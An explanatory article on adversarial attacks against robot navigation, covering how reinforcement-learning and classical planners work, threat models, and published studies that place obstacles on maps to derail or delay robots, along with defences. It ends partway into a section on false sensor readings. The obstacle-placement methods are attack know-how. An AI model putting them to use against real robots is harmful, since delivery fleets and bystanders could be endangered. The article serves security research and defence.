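# Security of Robot Navigation Learned by Reinforcement Learning

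## How a robot learns to find its way, and where an attacker can interfere

Robot navigation is the problem of moving a robot to a goal without hitting anything. Engineers have long solved it with classical planners, which are programs such as A* that search an explicit map for a route and involve no training. Over the past decade, researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. This training produces a learned navigation policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a map or sensor readings into the robot's next movement. Some robots use a learned policy to choose their whole route, while others use one for part of the job and leave the rest to classical software.

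An attacker can make a neural network produce a wrong output by deliberately changing its input, sometimes only slightly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. When the network steers a robot instead of labelling photographs, the error moves the robot, which then takes its next reading from a place where it should not be. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed attacks and defences published between 2021 and 2025 and still found research on the security of reinforcement learning "comparatively limited".

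### From an address to a wheel command

A sidewalk robot carrying a meal from a restaurant to a house several streets away must first work out where it is, a step engineers call localisation. Robot.com's delivery rovers use satellite positioning accurate to centimetres and sensors that measure acceleration and rotation (Betancourt, *Presenting the R-KNav Dataset and the FoMo Challenge*, 2026). Coco Robotics' Coco 2 delivery robot relies partly on visual positioning, which infers the location from camera images (TechRepublic, *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic’s Pokémon GO-Era Mapping*, 2026). Indoors, robots commonly use adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, as in *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino* (2024). The program keeps many guesses about the robot's position, compares each one with readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances to surrounding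 objects with laser light, and discards the guesses that fit badly.

A robot needs a map to make use of its position. Navigation software turns the map into a cost map, a grid that records how risky it is to drive through each cell. The robot may not enter cells with the highest value. *GenNav* (2020), a navigation system for indoor robots, enlarges every obstacle in this grid so that routes don't pass too close to it.

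A global planner then searches the grid for a route from the robot's cell to the goal. In Nav2, the main navigation package of the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), the A* planner charges for each step by a formula that Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, set out:

step cost = d × (1 + w × c / C)

Here d is the distance between the two cells, c is the risk value of the cell, C is the highest possible risk value, and w is a weight that the engineer sets. With w = 2, crossing a cell at half the maximum risk counts as twice as far as crossing an open one, and the planner goes round it whenever the way round counts as shorter.

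A local planner follows the route, which is a line on a grid, and checks fresh sensor data several times a second for obstacles missing from the map, such as a pedestrian or a parked bicycle. *GenNav* uses the dynamic window approach, which simulates a range of speeds and turning rates that the robot could reach in the next moment, discards those that end in a collision, and picks the best of the rest. The planner outputs a velocity command, consisting of a forward speed v and a turning rate ω, which motor control converts into wheel speeds. On a robot with two driven wheels a distance L apart, the left wheel has to run at v − ωL/2 and the right wheel at v + ωL/2. If the wheels are half a metre apart and the robot moves at 1 metre per second while turning left at 0.5 radians per second, the left wheel runs at 0.875 metres per second and the right wheel at 1.125.

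Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. If localisation is wrong by two metres, even a flawless planner will compute a route from the wrong position.

### Where a learned policy fits in

A learned policy can take over route planning. In that case, it receives the whole map as a grid, with the robot's cell and the goal marked, and returns the next step. Value iteration networks, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, do this with an approximate planning computation built into the layers of a neural network. The first attacks on learned route-finding, from 2017, targeted policies that plan on a map.

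Obstacle avoidance can also be learned. The input is a LiDAR scan, a list of distances in different directions, and the output is a velocity command. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveys what such systems have achieved outside simulation. Some groups replaced only the local planner and kept the classical map and route. Others trained one network to turn the scan directly into motion, with no explicit map, and these policies performed better in recent benchmarks in spaces with dense obstacles and narrow passages.

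A policy can also drive directly from camera images. Mistral AI's *Introducing Robostral Navigate* describes a model that receives images from one ordinary camera and an instruction in plain language, such as to leave the lobby and enter the supply room. The model outputs the point in the current image where the robot should move next and the direction the robot should face on arrival. If the target is outside the image, the model gives a displacement in metres and degrees instead. Other groups use LiDAR only in training. In *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026), a teacher policy receives LiDAR distances, and a student policy learns from it to navigate using distances estimated from a single camera.

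The placement of the learned component matters for security because it determines how much classical software can catch a bad decision before it reaches the wheels. If a learned planner sends the robot down the wrong street, a classical local planner can still brake for a wall. If one network turns pixels into velocities, no later stage will catch its mistakes unless engineers add a safety filter, a separate component that checks the network's commands and overrides any that break a safety condition.

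### How reward turns into a policy

Reinforcement learning describes navigation as a sequence of steps. At each step the world is in some state s, which covers the robot's position and speed and everything around it. The policy selects an action a: a move to a neighbouring cell, say, or a pair of velocities. The training program then returns a reward r, a number that its designers choose. A simple scheme would give +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for every step, so that dawdling costs something. Wu and colleagues write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of each action in a given state, and training searches for the policy that brings the largest expected return:

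G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. At γ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, so a distant goal barely influences the robot's next move.

A physical robot never has the full state. At each step, its policy receives an observation, such as a camera image, LiDAR distances, or an estimated position. Sensor attacks change this observation without changing the robot's surroundings.

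Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989, is the simplest method for seeing how the training works. The program keeps a table of Q-values. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every step the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The state s′ is the one the robot has just reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among all actions a′ available there. The expression in square brackets is a fresh estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the fresh estimate. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is −1, the best next Q-value is 8, γ is 0.9 and α is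 0.1. The fresh estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, the difference is 1.2, and the new entry is 5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 5.12. Over many thousands of attempts, the value of the goal spreads backwards through the table, one step at a time, to the places from which the robot can reach it.

A table doesn't work for camera images, since almost every image is new. DQN (deep Q-network, 2013) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values directly from inputs such as images. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic, 2016) trains a policy together with a network that estimates how good each state is, while many copies of the system gather experience in parallel. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) limits how much a single update can change the policy, which keeps training stable. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* calls PPO the de facto standard for methods that learn from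 the current policy's experience.

Once training ends, the numbers in the network usually stay fixed. On the pavement, a robot with a Q-network computes the Q-values for its current observation and takes the action with the highest one. If turning left scores 6.2 and turning right scores 6.1, an attacker only has to change the gap between the scores by just over 0.1 to make the robot turn right.

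### What A* guarantees and a learned policy does not

A* starts from the robot's cell and repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. As Macenski and colleagues note, the route it returns is optimal if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost and never falls by more than the cost of a step when the search takes that step. If no route exists, the search runs out of cells and the program reports failure. On 1,000 random trips across a simulated map of 10,000 square metres, a fifth of it blocked, Nav2's A* planner took only 89 milliseconds on average.

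All of this holds only for the map, which may not match the street. If a wall is missing from the map, A* can plan a route through it. A false obstacle can do only limited damage, because it can close routes but cannot open any. If the best route and its safety margin stay clear, that route remains the best, and A* still finds it or one equally good.

A learned policy has no such limit, because every cell of the map, or every pixel of the image, is an input to the network and can affect the output. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) gives an example from a cooking game called Overcooked. Before play began, the attack placed extra onions or dishes on empty counters or put onions into a pot, favouring arrangements that the trained policy had rarely met. Wang and Liu observed that these objects seldom got in the way, yet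 the reward dropped significantly. The policy failed because the scene was unfamiliar, although its old moves would mostly still have worked. A delivery robot's policy might fail in the same way, but the size of the effect does not carry over, because the game contains no robot and its kitchens are tiny.

Unfamiliar scenes are a problem even without an attacker, because a learned policy has to generalise from the places where it was trained. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that move among people, lists generalisation to new environments among the open challenges, along with the gap between simulation and reality. Mistral AI trained its model on about 400,000 simulated trips through 6,000 scenes, and reports a success rate of 79.4% in simulated environments from the training set and 76.6% in environments held out of training. The model did only slightly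 worse in new environments, but nearly one trip in four there failed without any interference.

Errors also accumulate. A policy that made independent errors at 1% of steps would complete 200 steps without an error only about 13% of the time. A single wrong step is usually harmless, but it takes the robot slightly off its usual paths, where the next observation resembles the training data less and another error is more likely. Policies that merely copy recorded human driving are most prone to this, since good drivers rarely show how to recover from a bad position. Reinforcement learning helps because the system makes its own mistakes during training and is rewarded for recovering. Mistral AI credits a final stage of reinforcement learning with a 3.2% gain in success rate. An attacker can exploit what remains of the problem, since one well-placed disturbance may be enough to push the robot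 into situations that its training barely covered, where the policy's errors compound without further interference.

Classical methods do not always fail less often than learned ones. In *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?*, Selvaraj, Mitrevski and Houben (2025) compared the two on a wheeled robot in a university hallway. Their classical method was a potential field planner, which treats the goal as an attracting force and obstacles as repelling ones. It failed in a confined space because one obstacle was to the side of the robot, outside its field of view. A network that combined LiDAR and camera data got through in four of five attempts, and one that used LiDAR alone got through in two of five. This is weak evidence about how learned and classical methods compare in general, because the networks had learned from human demonstrations in the same hallway,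 without reinforcement learning, and the classical planner ran only once per scenario. Better evidence is scarce. Of the nine earlier learning-based systems that Selvaraj and colleagues list, only two were compared with a conventional baseline.

### Entry points

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and when. Wu and colleagues sort attacks on reinforcement learning by five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. For a robot in use, it is more practical to sort them by where a person could gain access. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the policy's internal parameters, while a black-box attack works without them, for instance by watching how the robot reacts or by practising on a substitute policy.

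| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Access | Knowledge | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Obstacles, free space or risk values | Write access to the stored map or its updates, or objects in view while robots survey the area | The map and the likely goal; policy parameters make the attack more precise | Before the trip or at a map update |
| Sensors | Camera images, LiDAR distances or estimated position | The data stream inside the robot, or a transmitter or light source within range | White-box for the most precise attacks; black-box through a substitute policy | During the trip, often at many steps |
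| Surroundings | Objects, printed patterns, or the movements of people and other robots | Physical presence along the route | Anything from casual observation to full parameters | Before the robot arrives, or as it passes |
| Training data or simulator | Recorded trips, rewards, simulated scenes or a ready-made model | A way to contribute to or alter the training material | The training method; the final parameters are unnecessary | Before deployment, with the effect appearing later |
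| Ordinary software | Goals, commands, accounts or the policy file | A network connection, a login or a software flaw | The robot's software; nothing about the policy | Whenever the attacker can reach the system |

The rows differ most in what the attacker needs at the moment of the attack. Most published attacks alter the policy's observations, which, as Wang and Liu point out, requires real-time access to the system. An attacker who can rewrite a robot's camera stream can probably do more harm by simpler means. Wang and Liu consider moving objects beforehand the more realistic threat to robots because it doesn't require access to the system. However, their own attack used the policy's parameters, which a passer-by would not have, to decide which objects to place.

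Training gives an attacker more time and more places to interfere. According to *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025), Coco Robotics builds its driving models from fleet video, simulated streets, 3D scenes reconstructed from real footage, and corrections by the human operators who watch over the robots. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the robots also spend about a week driving around each new city before launch to map pavements, ramps and obstacles. Other developers use similar material, and they all have to trust its sources. The most studied abuse of that trust is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. A trigger can be as simple as a printed patch on the floor.

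The attack in the last row of the table requires no machine learning. Someone who takes over the account that assigns destinations can send the robot anywhere, even if its navigation policy is perfectly robust.

### What the attacker is after

Causing a collision is an attacker's most obvious aim and often the hardest to achieve. A false map alone will rarely cause one, because the attacker also has to defeat the part of the system that works from fresh sensor data at close range. On many robots, that part is classical rather than learned, or has a safety filter behind it.

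Diversion means sending the robot to or through a place the attacker has picked, perhaps to steal its cargo. The attacker must control a whole series of decisions, because a robot that recovers after two wrong turns still arrives at the right place. Tampering with the map or the destination works better for this than tampering with the sensors.

A delayed robot still reaches its goal, but late or by a longer route. A single delay looks like ordinary traffic and may go unnoticed, but delays add up across a fleet. A standstill is easier to notice and may be easier to cause, since cautious software stops the robot when its inputs make no sense. A stopped robot is usually the least dangerous outcome for bystanders, but not when it stops in the middle of a road crossing. A safety filter that halts the robot at any sign of uncertainty lets an attacker stop it there.

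Many experiments, including Wang and Liu's, measure only how much reward the policy loses, and a low reward could mean either a crash or a slow trip. Others report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials or states in which the policy does what the attacker intended. This rate is meaningful only alongside the attacker's goal, because making a robot turn left once achieves much less than bringing it to a chosen address.

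### Where reinforcement learning steers robots today

In a survey that also appeared at AAAI-25, Tang and colleagues concluded that most commercially deployed wheeled robots still relied mainly on classical navigation software. They explained that learned policies were less safe, less interpretable and less able to cope with new places. Where reinforcement learning had succeeded in the real world, it was mostly as one component of a modular system.

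Classical navigation software has a long lead over learned navigation in practical use. *The Marathon 2* (2020), which introduced Nav2, says that very few systems have influenced the mobile robot industry as much as Nav2's predecessor, the ROS Navigation Stack. Macenski and colleagues write that dozens, if not hundreds, of companies and researchers have proven Nav2's default planner over ten years. That planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which A* builds on, and accepts routes about 5% longer to stay farther from obstacles.

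Learning to walk is different from learning to navigate, though news reports easily blur the two. A robot that has learned to climb stairs by trial and error may still get its route from a conventional planner. Tang and colleagues name ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics and Swiss-Mile as companies that use reinforcement learning to control the legs of four-legged robots. Swiss-Mile has since become Rivr, which Amazon bought in March 2026, according to Blasting News' *Amazon acquisisce Rivr* (2026). *Amazon Just Bought a Company That Makes Four-Legged Robots* (Small, 2026) reports that Amazon is in the early stages of testing how such robots could carry parcels from van to doorstep.

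Coco is the clearest commercial case of reinforcement learning being used for navigation itself. Zhou, its chief AI scientist, writes that the company fine-tunes its driving models with reinforcement learning in simulation. He gives no figure for how much of the fleet's driving these models handle, and in October 2025 human operators still monitored the robots and could step in. By February 2026, the company had told Jones that Coco 2 operates fully autonomously, including on streets and bike lanes at up to 13 miles per hour. If a model trained this way is choosing the path, a wrong choice now has more serious consequences because the robot is moving faster.

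Other delivery companies are also moving away from purely classical software, though not necessarily to reinforcement learning. Betancourt writes that sidewalk robots, including Robot.com's, have run for decades on separate, rule-based modules. In June 2026 Robot.com announced a dataset of 10,000 hours of recordings from its fleet and invited outsiders to train models on it and compare the results with its current system. Training on such recordings is typically imitation learning. Only 30 minutes of the recordings are open to everyone; outsiders can request a 300-hour portion through a form and have to contact the company for the rest. Serve Robotics is combining large pretrained models with its existing navigation software, which includes detailed maps, according to *Robotics and Edge AI*, a page from its supplier NVIDIA.

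In the research project *NavRL++* (2026), several kinds of real robot used policies trained by reinforcement learning to explore unknown spaces and carry out inspections. Training deliberately included sensor errors, delays and imprecise motor responses, which made the policies more robust in simulation. Smooth motion and very tight spaces remained difficult.

No company or institute appears to have published a count of robots that navigate using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Serve had deployed more than 2,000 sidewalk robots, one of its goals for 2025, according to The Robot Report, and Robot.com had more than 400 in service in June 2026. Neither company's fleet figure shows how many robots use such a policy.

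## Obstacles added to the map, from 2017

An attacker targeting an image classifier can alter thousands of pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice, but each cell of a grid map is either free or blocked, so the smallest possible change turns one free cell into an obstacle. Liu, Niu and colleagues presented *A Method to Effectively Detect Vulnerabilities on Path Planning of VIN* at a security conference in Beijing in December 2017. They reported what they called the first experiment in disturbing a value iteration network (VIN) with such changes. They chose this kind of planner because it copes better than most learned planners with maps outside its training set.

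Three more studies followed in 2018, on Q-learning, DQN and A3C. Wenjia Niu of Beijing Jiaotong University co-wrote all four studies and the survey that describes them together, *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The early evidence on this kind of attack therefore comes almost entirely from one research group.

### An obstacle beside the route

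Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole map, the start and the goal, knows that a VIN is planning the route, and can obtain that route. The attacker doesn't need the network's parameters. From trial runs, they drew three rules about where an added obstacle disturbs the route:

- The farther the obstacle is from the route, the less it disturbs it.
- Obstacles near a turning point work best.
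- Obstacles close to the destination are less likely to change the route.

They turned the rules into a score for every free cell:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cell to the route. The distances d₂, to the nearest turning point, and d₃, to the destination, are each the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. The weight w₃ is constant, so the last term grows steadily with distance from the destination. The weights w₁ and w₂ shrink exponentially with distance, so their terms peak a short way from the route or the turn and then fade. Cells on the route score zero, so the method picks cells beside the route and leaves the route open.

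On a plain grid, such an obstacle could not stop A* from finding the best route, because that route stays clear. In a VIN, the obstacle changes the numbers the network computes for nearby cells, and its built-in planning computation can spread the change across the map. Liu and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate this way as the network repeats its calculation.

They generated 20,000 random maps of 28 by 28 cells and trained the network on half of them. From the rest, they removed the maps that the network could not solve and kept 5,000 for the attack. Obstacles placed on their scored cells disturbed the route more often than obstacles placed at random within promising areas, such as those around turning points. On one sample map, four of the five highest-scoring cells changed the route. They conceded that the success rates were not very high, partly because the start and goal on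 some maps are so close together that hardly any obstacle could affect the route.

In *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018) used the same method to add one obstacle to each of 5,000 random maps, again of 28 by 28 cells. They then compared the network's routes before and after the change.

| Effect of one added obstacle | Maps | Share |
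|---|---|---|
| The new route does not reach the goal | 1,632 | 32.6% |
| The new route is clearly different | 204 | 4.1% |
| The new route makes a small detour | 1,076 | 21.5% |
| The route is unchanged | 2,088 | 41.8% |

Wang and colleagues count the first two rows as successful attacks, which gives an attack success rate of 36.7%. They call a route clearly different if it runs more than four cells away from the old one. The new route does not have to be longer, so some of those 204 attacks may not have harmed the robot's performance. The 1,632 maps on which the robot never arrives are much stronger evidence of harm, but the attack may not have caused all of these failures. Liu and colleagues first removed the maps that the network could not solve, and Wang and colleagues do not mention doing this.

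### Predicting the weak cells in Q-learning

In the Q-learning study, Yingxiao Xiang and colleagues tried to predict which cells would interfere with the robot's path if an attacker blocked them. According to the 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues, the prediction used four geometric factors. Three are the candidate cell's distances to a reference point called the key point, to the robot's original path, and to a line of evenly spaced points that starts at the key point. Closer cells are more likely to interfere. The fourth is the angle at the key point between the candidate cell and the goal.

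The model calculates a weighted sum of the factors for each cell and selects the ten cells with the highest totals. Xiang and colleagues derived the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of measurements along which data vary most. This choice is questionable because a factor can vary greatly from cell to cell and still be a poor predictor of whether an obstacle there will interfere.

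With suitable settings, the model's precision (the share of selected cells that did interfere) reached about 70% on maps of 28 by 28 cells. An obstacle that only bends the path can also count as interference, so this figure does not mean that the robot failed on 70% of maps.

### When a near-tie does harm

*Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training* (Bai, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes a white-box attack that uses the network's Q-values to find weak cells on the map. The network gave each cell four Q-values, one for each direction. Bai and colleagues first marked the cells whose best direction differed from that of at least one neighbour. These cells form boundary lines on the map, where the robot goes right on one side and down on the other. From these cells, they kept only those whose Q-values for "right" and "down" were in the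 closest 3%.

A small grid shows why a near-tie between Q-values might matter and why it isn't enough. The robot starts in the top left corner of an open grid of 5 by 5 cells, and the goal is in the bottom right. It receives a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every shortest route has eight moves, four to the right and four down. The reward comes with the eighth move, so at the start it is discounted seven times, and "right" and "down" both have a Q-value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. An attacker can change the robot's choice by lowering one of them by 0.001. The robot still arrives after eight moves, because both choices begin a shortest route.

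Now suppose the attacker fills the second row with obstacles, except for its leftmost cell. The top row becomes a dead end. The robot can still reach the goal in eight moves if it starts by going down, but if it goes right first, it has to come back. The correct Q-values for this map are 0.478 for "down" and 0.9⁹, or about 0.387, for "right". A robot with these values goes down and takes the shortest route.

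A robot that keeps the values it learned on the open grid still has tied values at the start, so it may go right. If it enters the dead end, it will try to move down by the time it reaches the top right corner, where its old values favour "down" (0.729) over "left" (0.590). The wall blocks that move, and since nothing corrects the robot's values, it tries the same move again and again, although twelve moves would take it back out and on to the goal.

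A near-tie does harm only if the map contains a place where the wrong move has serious consequences and the robot's learned values do not match its current map. Errors in these values are more likely to matter on large maps. On an open grid of 100 by 100 cells with the same discount, the shortest route takes 198 moves, so the goal's value at the start is only about a billionth of its full reward. The values of right and wrong moves there differ by even less, and a neural network's ordinary estimation error is likely to be far larger. Engineers can reduce this problem by using a discount factor closer to 1 or adding rewards along the way.

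Bai and colleagues also searched for places where the highest Q-value changes sharply along the robot's path. They treated the path as a line in three dimensions, two for the position on the map and one for the highest Q-value there. A large angle between two successive segments of the line means the value has changed abruptly. They flagged the largest 1% of these angles.

The survey reproduces Bai's results for one map, which list seven suspected cells, all on a boundary line. The highest Q-values in these cells ranged from about 48 to 141, while the Q-values for "right" and "down" differed by only 0.02 to 0.70. Obstacles on six of the seven cells disturbed the robot. The exception was the cell with the largest difference, which fits the near-tie idea, but seven cells on one map are very weak evidence. The evidence for sharp value changes is even weaker, because three of the seven cells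 also ranked among the largest angles, and the obstacle on one of those three did not disturb the robot.

The maps measured only 16 by 16 and 17 by 17 cells. More seriously, the method became less accurate as training went on. With enough training, the network settled on a path despite the added obstacle, although it learned more slowly. In terms of the 5 by 5 grid, the robot had corrected its values. The attack therefore mostly delays learning, and it is better suited to someone who can alter the map during training than to someone who faces a finished policy.

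### A baffle across the steepest rise in value

The A3C study, *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2018), reported much higher success rates. At each step, the robot learns only whether there is an obstacle, which directions are open and whether it has reached the goal. It never receives the whole map, so small changes spread across the map would be useless. The attack instead adds a short wall, which Chen and colleagues call "baffle-like".

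The value estimates that A3C learns alongside its policy are lowest near the start and near obstacles, and highest near the goal. The attacker needs them to place the wall:

1. Starting from the robot's start, trace the direction in which the value rises fastest, and fit a smooth curve to the points along it.
2. Find the existing obstacle nearest to the curve on each side. If one side has no obstacles, use the edge of the map.
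3. Shift the curve sideways to those limits. The strip between them is the "gradient band".
4. Put a baffle across the band. A map with N cells on each side yields 2 × (N − 1) candidate baffles, or 198 for a map of 100 by 100.

The band roughly follows the robot's learned route, and a baffle there blocks the robot at a point where the learned values strongly favour moving forward. To get round the baffle, the robot has to move sideways or back, towards positions with lower learned values.

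An attack counted as successful if the robot did not reach the goal or took too long. The paper does not give the time limit, but its scores for three late arrivals, after 85, 94 and 109 seconds, are all consistent with a limit of 30 seconds. The paper lists results for 16 altered maps of 20 by 20 cells. The robot failed to reach the goal on 12 of them, arrived late on three, and arrived in 8 seconds on the other.

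Chen and colleagues tested ten map sizes, from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100 cells, with 1,000 random maps of each size. Their main measure was "generation precision", the share of generated baffles that led to a successful attack, averaged over the 1,000 maps. It ranged from 91.91% at 100 by 100 cells to 96.59% at 20 by 20. Most of the failed baffles were close to the start or the goal. Liu and colleagues had found the same weakness near the destination.

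The baffles did not close off the goal. Chen and colleagues report that a robot using Q-learning went around them and reached the goal, while the A3C robot did not, which shows that the A3C robot failed because of its policy. The result is weaker evidence that Q-learning is safer, because Chen and colleagues give no success rate for it and do not explain whether that robot could keep learning on the altered map. The A3C robot had trained on the clean map and then had to cope with the baffle, much like the robot in the dead end with its old values.

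It is unclear how much the gradient band contributes to the high success rates, because a policy trained on a single map may fail after almost any change that puts a wall in its way. Comparing the results with those for randomly placed walls of the same length would help measure the band's contribution. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for single obstacles, but the A3C study did not.

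All four experiments used simulated grids, most of them tiny. If a cell were half a metre wide, a grid of 28 by 28 cells would cover a room 14 metres across, and the largest A3C map would be 50 metres across. The simulated robots also had no local planner or fresh LiDAR scan to correct a bad route. The studies show that a learned route planner can fail even when a clear path remains, but their percentages do not transfer to a delivery robot.

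### Training on one altered map

Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence based on adversarial training, which means training a policy on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. This normally needs many attacked examples, but they retrained the robot with just one, chosen at random from the successful baffles on a map, and then tested it on all the others for that map.

Chen and colleagues measured "immune precision", the share of these other baffles that no longer stopped or delayed the robot. It was 98.64% on the smallest maps and 93.89% on the largest. The paper's text gives 93.89% as the minimum, but its table lists 93.02% for maps of 70 by 70 cells. Overall, they reported 95.50% for their method, just below the 96.54% for traditional adversarial training. Gradient regularisation, which penalises a network for reacting strongly to small input changes, reached 83.67%.

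Retraining on one example is faster. On maps of 100 by 100 cells, it took about 24 minutes, compared with almost nine hours for the traditional method. If these are times for a single map, the traditional method would have needed years to cover all 10,000 maps on the one desktop computer that the paper lists, so the comparison probably used far fewer maps.

The defence probably works because the baffles are so alike. They all cross the same band on the same map, so a robot that has learned to get round one has learned most of what it needs to get round the others. The baffles that still worked were mostly in parts of the band already crowded with obstacles. However, Chen and colleagues computed all the test baffles from the old policy's values. An attacker could run the same steps on the retrained policy and look for its new gradient band. The study does not test the defence against such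 an attack, or whether retraining on one map helps on another.

### Recognising the maps that work

Wang and colleagues wrote a program to judge whether an added obstacle had worked, which previously required a person to look at each pair of routes. The program first checks whether the two routes end in the same cell and whether they are identical, which settles the cases in the first and last rows of the table above. For the others, it draws both routes in one picture, and a trained classifier decides whether the picture shows a small detour or a clearly different route.

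The best classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that needs relatively little training data. It was right in 97% of test cases, while a convolutional neural network was right in 76%. Detours are far more common than clearly different routes, so always choosing "detour" would be right 84% of the time on the original pictures. The whole procedure took 0.22 seconds for 100 pairs of maps, compared with roughly 300 seconds by eye. A journal version, *A Training-Based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples in Path Planning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues), appeared in April 2021.

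The 2019 survey lists this work among the defences, but it is mainly a research tool for counting successful attacks. The program compares the altered map with the original, which a robot under attack may no longer have. An operator who keeps a trusted copy could check a map update in the same way, by planning the route on both maps and investigating if planning fails on the updated map or the routes differ widely. The program still could not distinguish an attacker's obstacle from a real one, such as a new fence.

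### The same attack on A*

In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) at University College London tested whether added obstacles can also harm A*, a planner that is not learned. If they can, a robot company cannot avoid the problem by staying with A*. Their attacker wants to delay the robot without attracting attention, so it adds only one obstacle. The obstacle exists only in the robot's cost map, which the attacker changes through malicious software or by intercepting the robot's data. The attacker also knows the map, the robot's position and its goal.

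The attack uses A*, the robot's own planning algorithm, to choose where to put an imaginary obstacle. It computes the robot's normal route, then reruns A* with the obstacle at each step along that route in turn. It picks the position that produces the longest new route without blocking every way to the goal. Nav2's A* planner averaged 89 milliseconds per search on its large test map, and at that speed, testing every step of a 500-step route would take about 45 seconds. Szvoren and colleagues therefore ran the attack while the robot was already moving, so the obstacle sometimes appeared too late.

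In simulation, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot 3 drove from the centre of a warehouse to 23 goals, three times with the attack and three times without. The chosen obstacles were mostly in narrow passages and at corners. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, on three small real courses.

| Setting | Mean delay | Mean increase in travel time | Reported success rate |
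|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
| Real robot, T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |

The success rates are a poor measure of harm because an attack that delayed the robot by a quarter of a second on the turn counts as much as one that nearly doubled its travel time in the tunnel. The delay depended mainly on how good the next-best route was, and in the tunnel it was poor. The tunnel was the only course where delays were greater on the real robot than in simulation, although Szvoren and colleagues write that delays on the real robot were "even more pronounced". Averaged over the three courses, the real robot's travel time rose by 32.49%, slightly less than in simulation.

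The Go1 run is the only one of these experiments that used a physical robot, and the conditions were favorable. Without an attack, the trips lasted only about 12 to 16 seconds, and an external tracking system gave the robot its position. The robot's sensors could not detect the false obstacle, so navigation software that clears obstacles from the cost map when a LiDAR scan shows free space could remove it as the robot approaches. The study did not test this countermeasure.

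A false map can therefore impair a robot's navigation even if the robot has learned nothing. A* still found the best route that the false map allowed. To delay the robot, the attacker had to put the obstacle on its route. Against the VIN, an obstacle beside the route was enough, and on about a third of Wang's maps the new route never reached the goal. Learning seems to add this second kind of failure, in which the robot does not reach the goal although a route is open. The comparison is indirect, because none of these studies ran A* and a learned policy on the same altered maps. Doing so would be easy and would settle the matter better than any of the figures above.

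Some planners that involve no learning also lack the guarantees of A*. An optimisation-based planner starts with a rough trajectory and improves it in small steps, and it can get stuck on a poor one. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) tested two such planners for drones with four rotors. The obstacle was a second robot whose position the attacker chose. The attacker observed how randomly placed obstacles affected the planner, fitted a statistical model to its behaviour, and used the model to find the most disruptive positions. According to Szvoren and colleagues, the planners were consistently vulnerable, with plans failing or taking longer to compute. A guarantee of finding an open route may therefore matter more than whether the planner was trained.

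An attacker may not need to know which planner the robot uses. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes such a method for robot arms. It gives each small volume of space a score in a heat map, then places a limited number of obstacles to cover the highest total score between the arm's starting point and its target. The method keeps the area immediately around both points clear, because an obstacle there could make the task trivially impossible.

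## False sensor readings, from video games in 2017 to driving robots in 2026

Sensor readings, unlike the cells of a grid map, can shift by any amount, so an attacker can alter many readings by a tiny amount each. In 2017, researchers showed that such changes make systems that learned video games by reinforcement learning play badly. Experiments on physical robots followed in 2022 and 2026.

### How small errors add up

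Consider a robot that steers by a very simple rule. Its LiDAR measures 36 distances, one every 10 degrees. The robot multiplies each distance by a weight and adds up the results to get its turning rate:

ω = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆x₃₆

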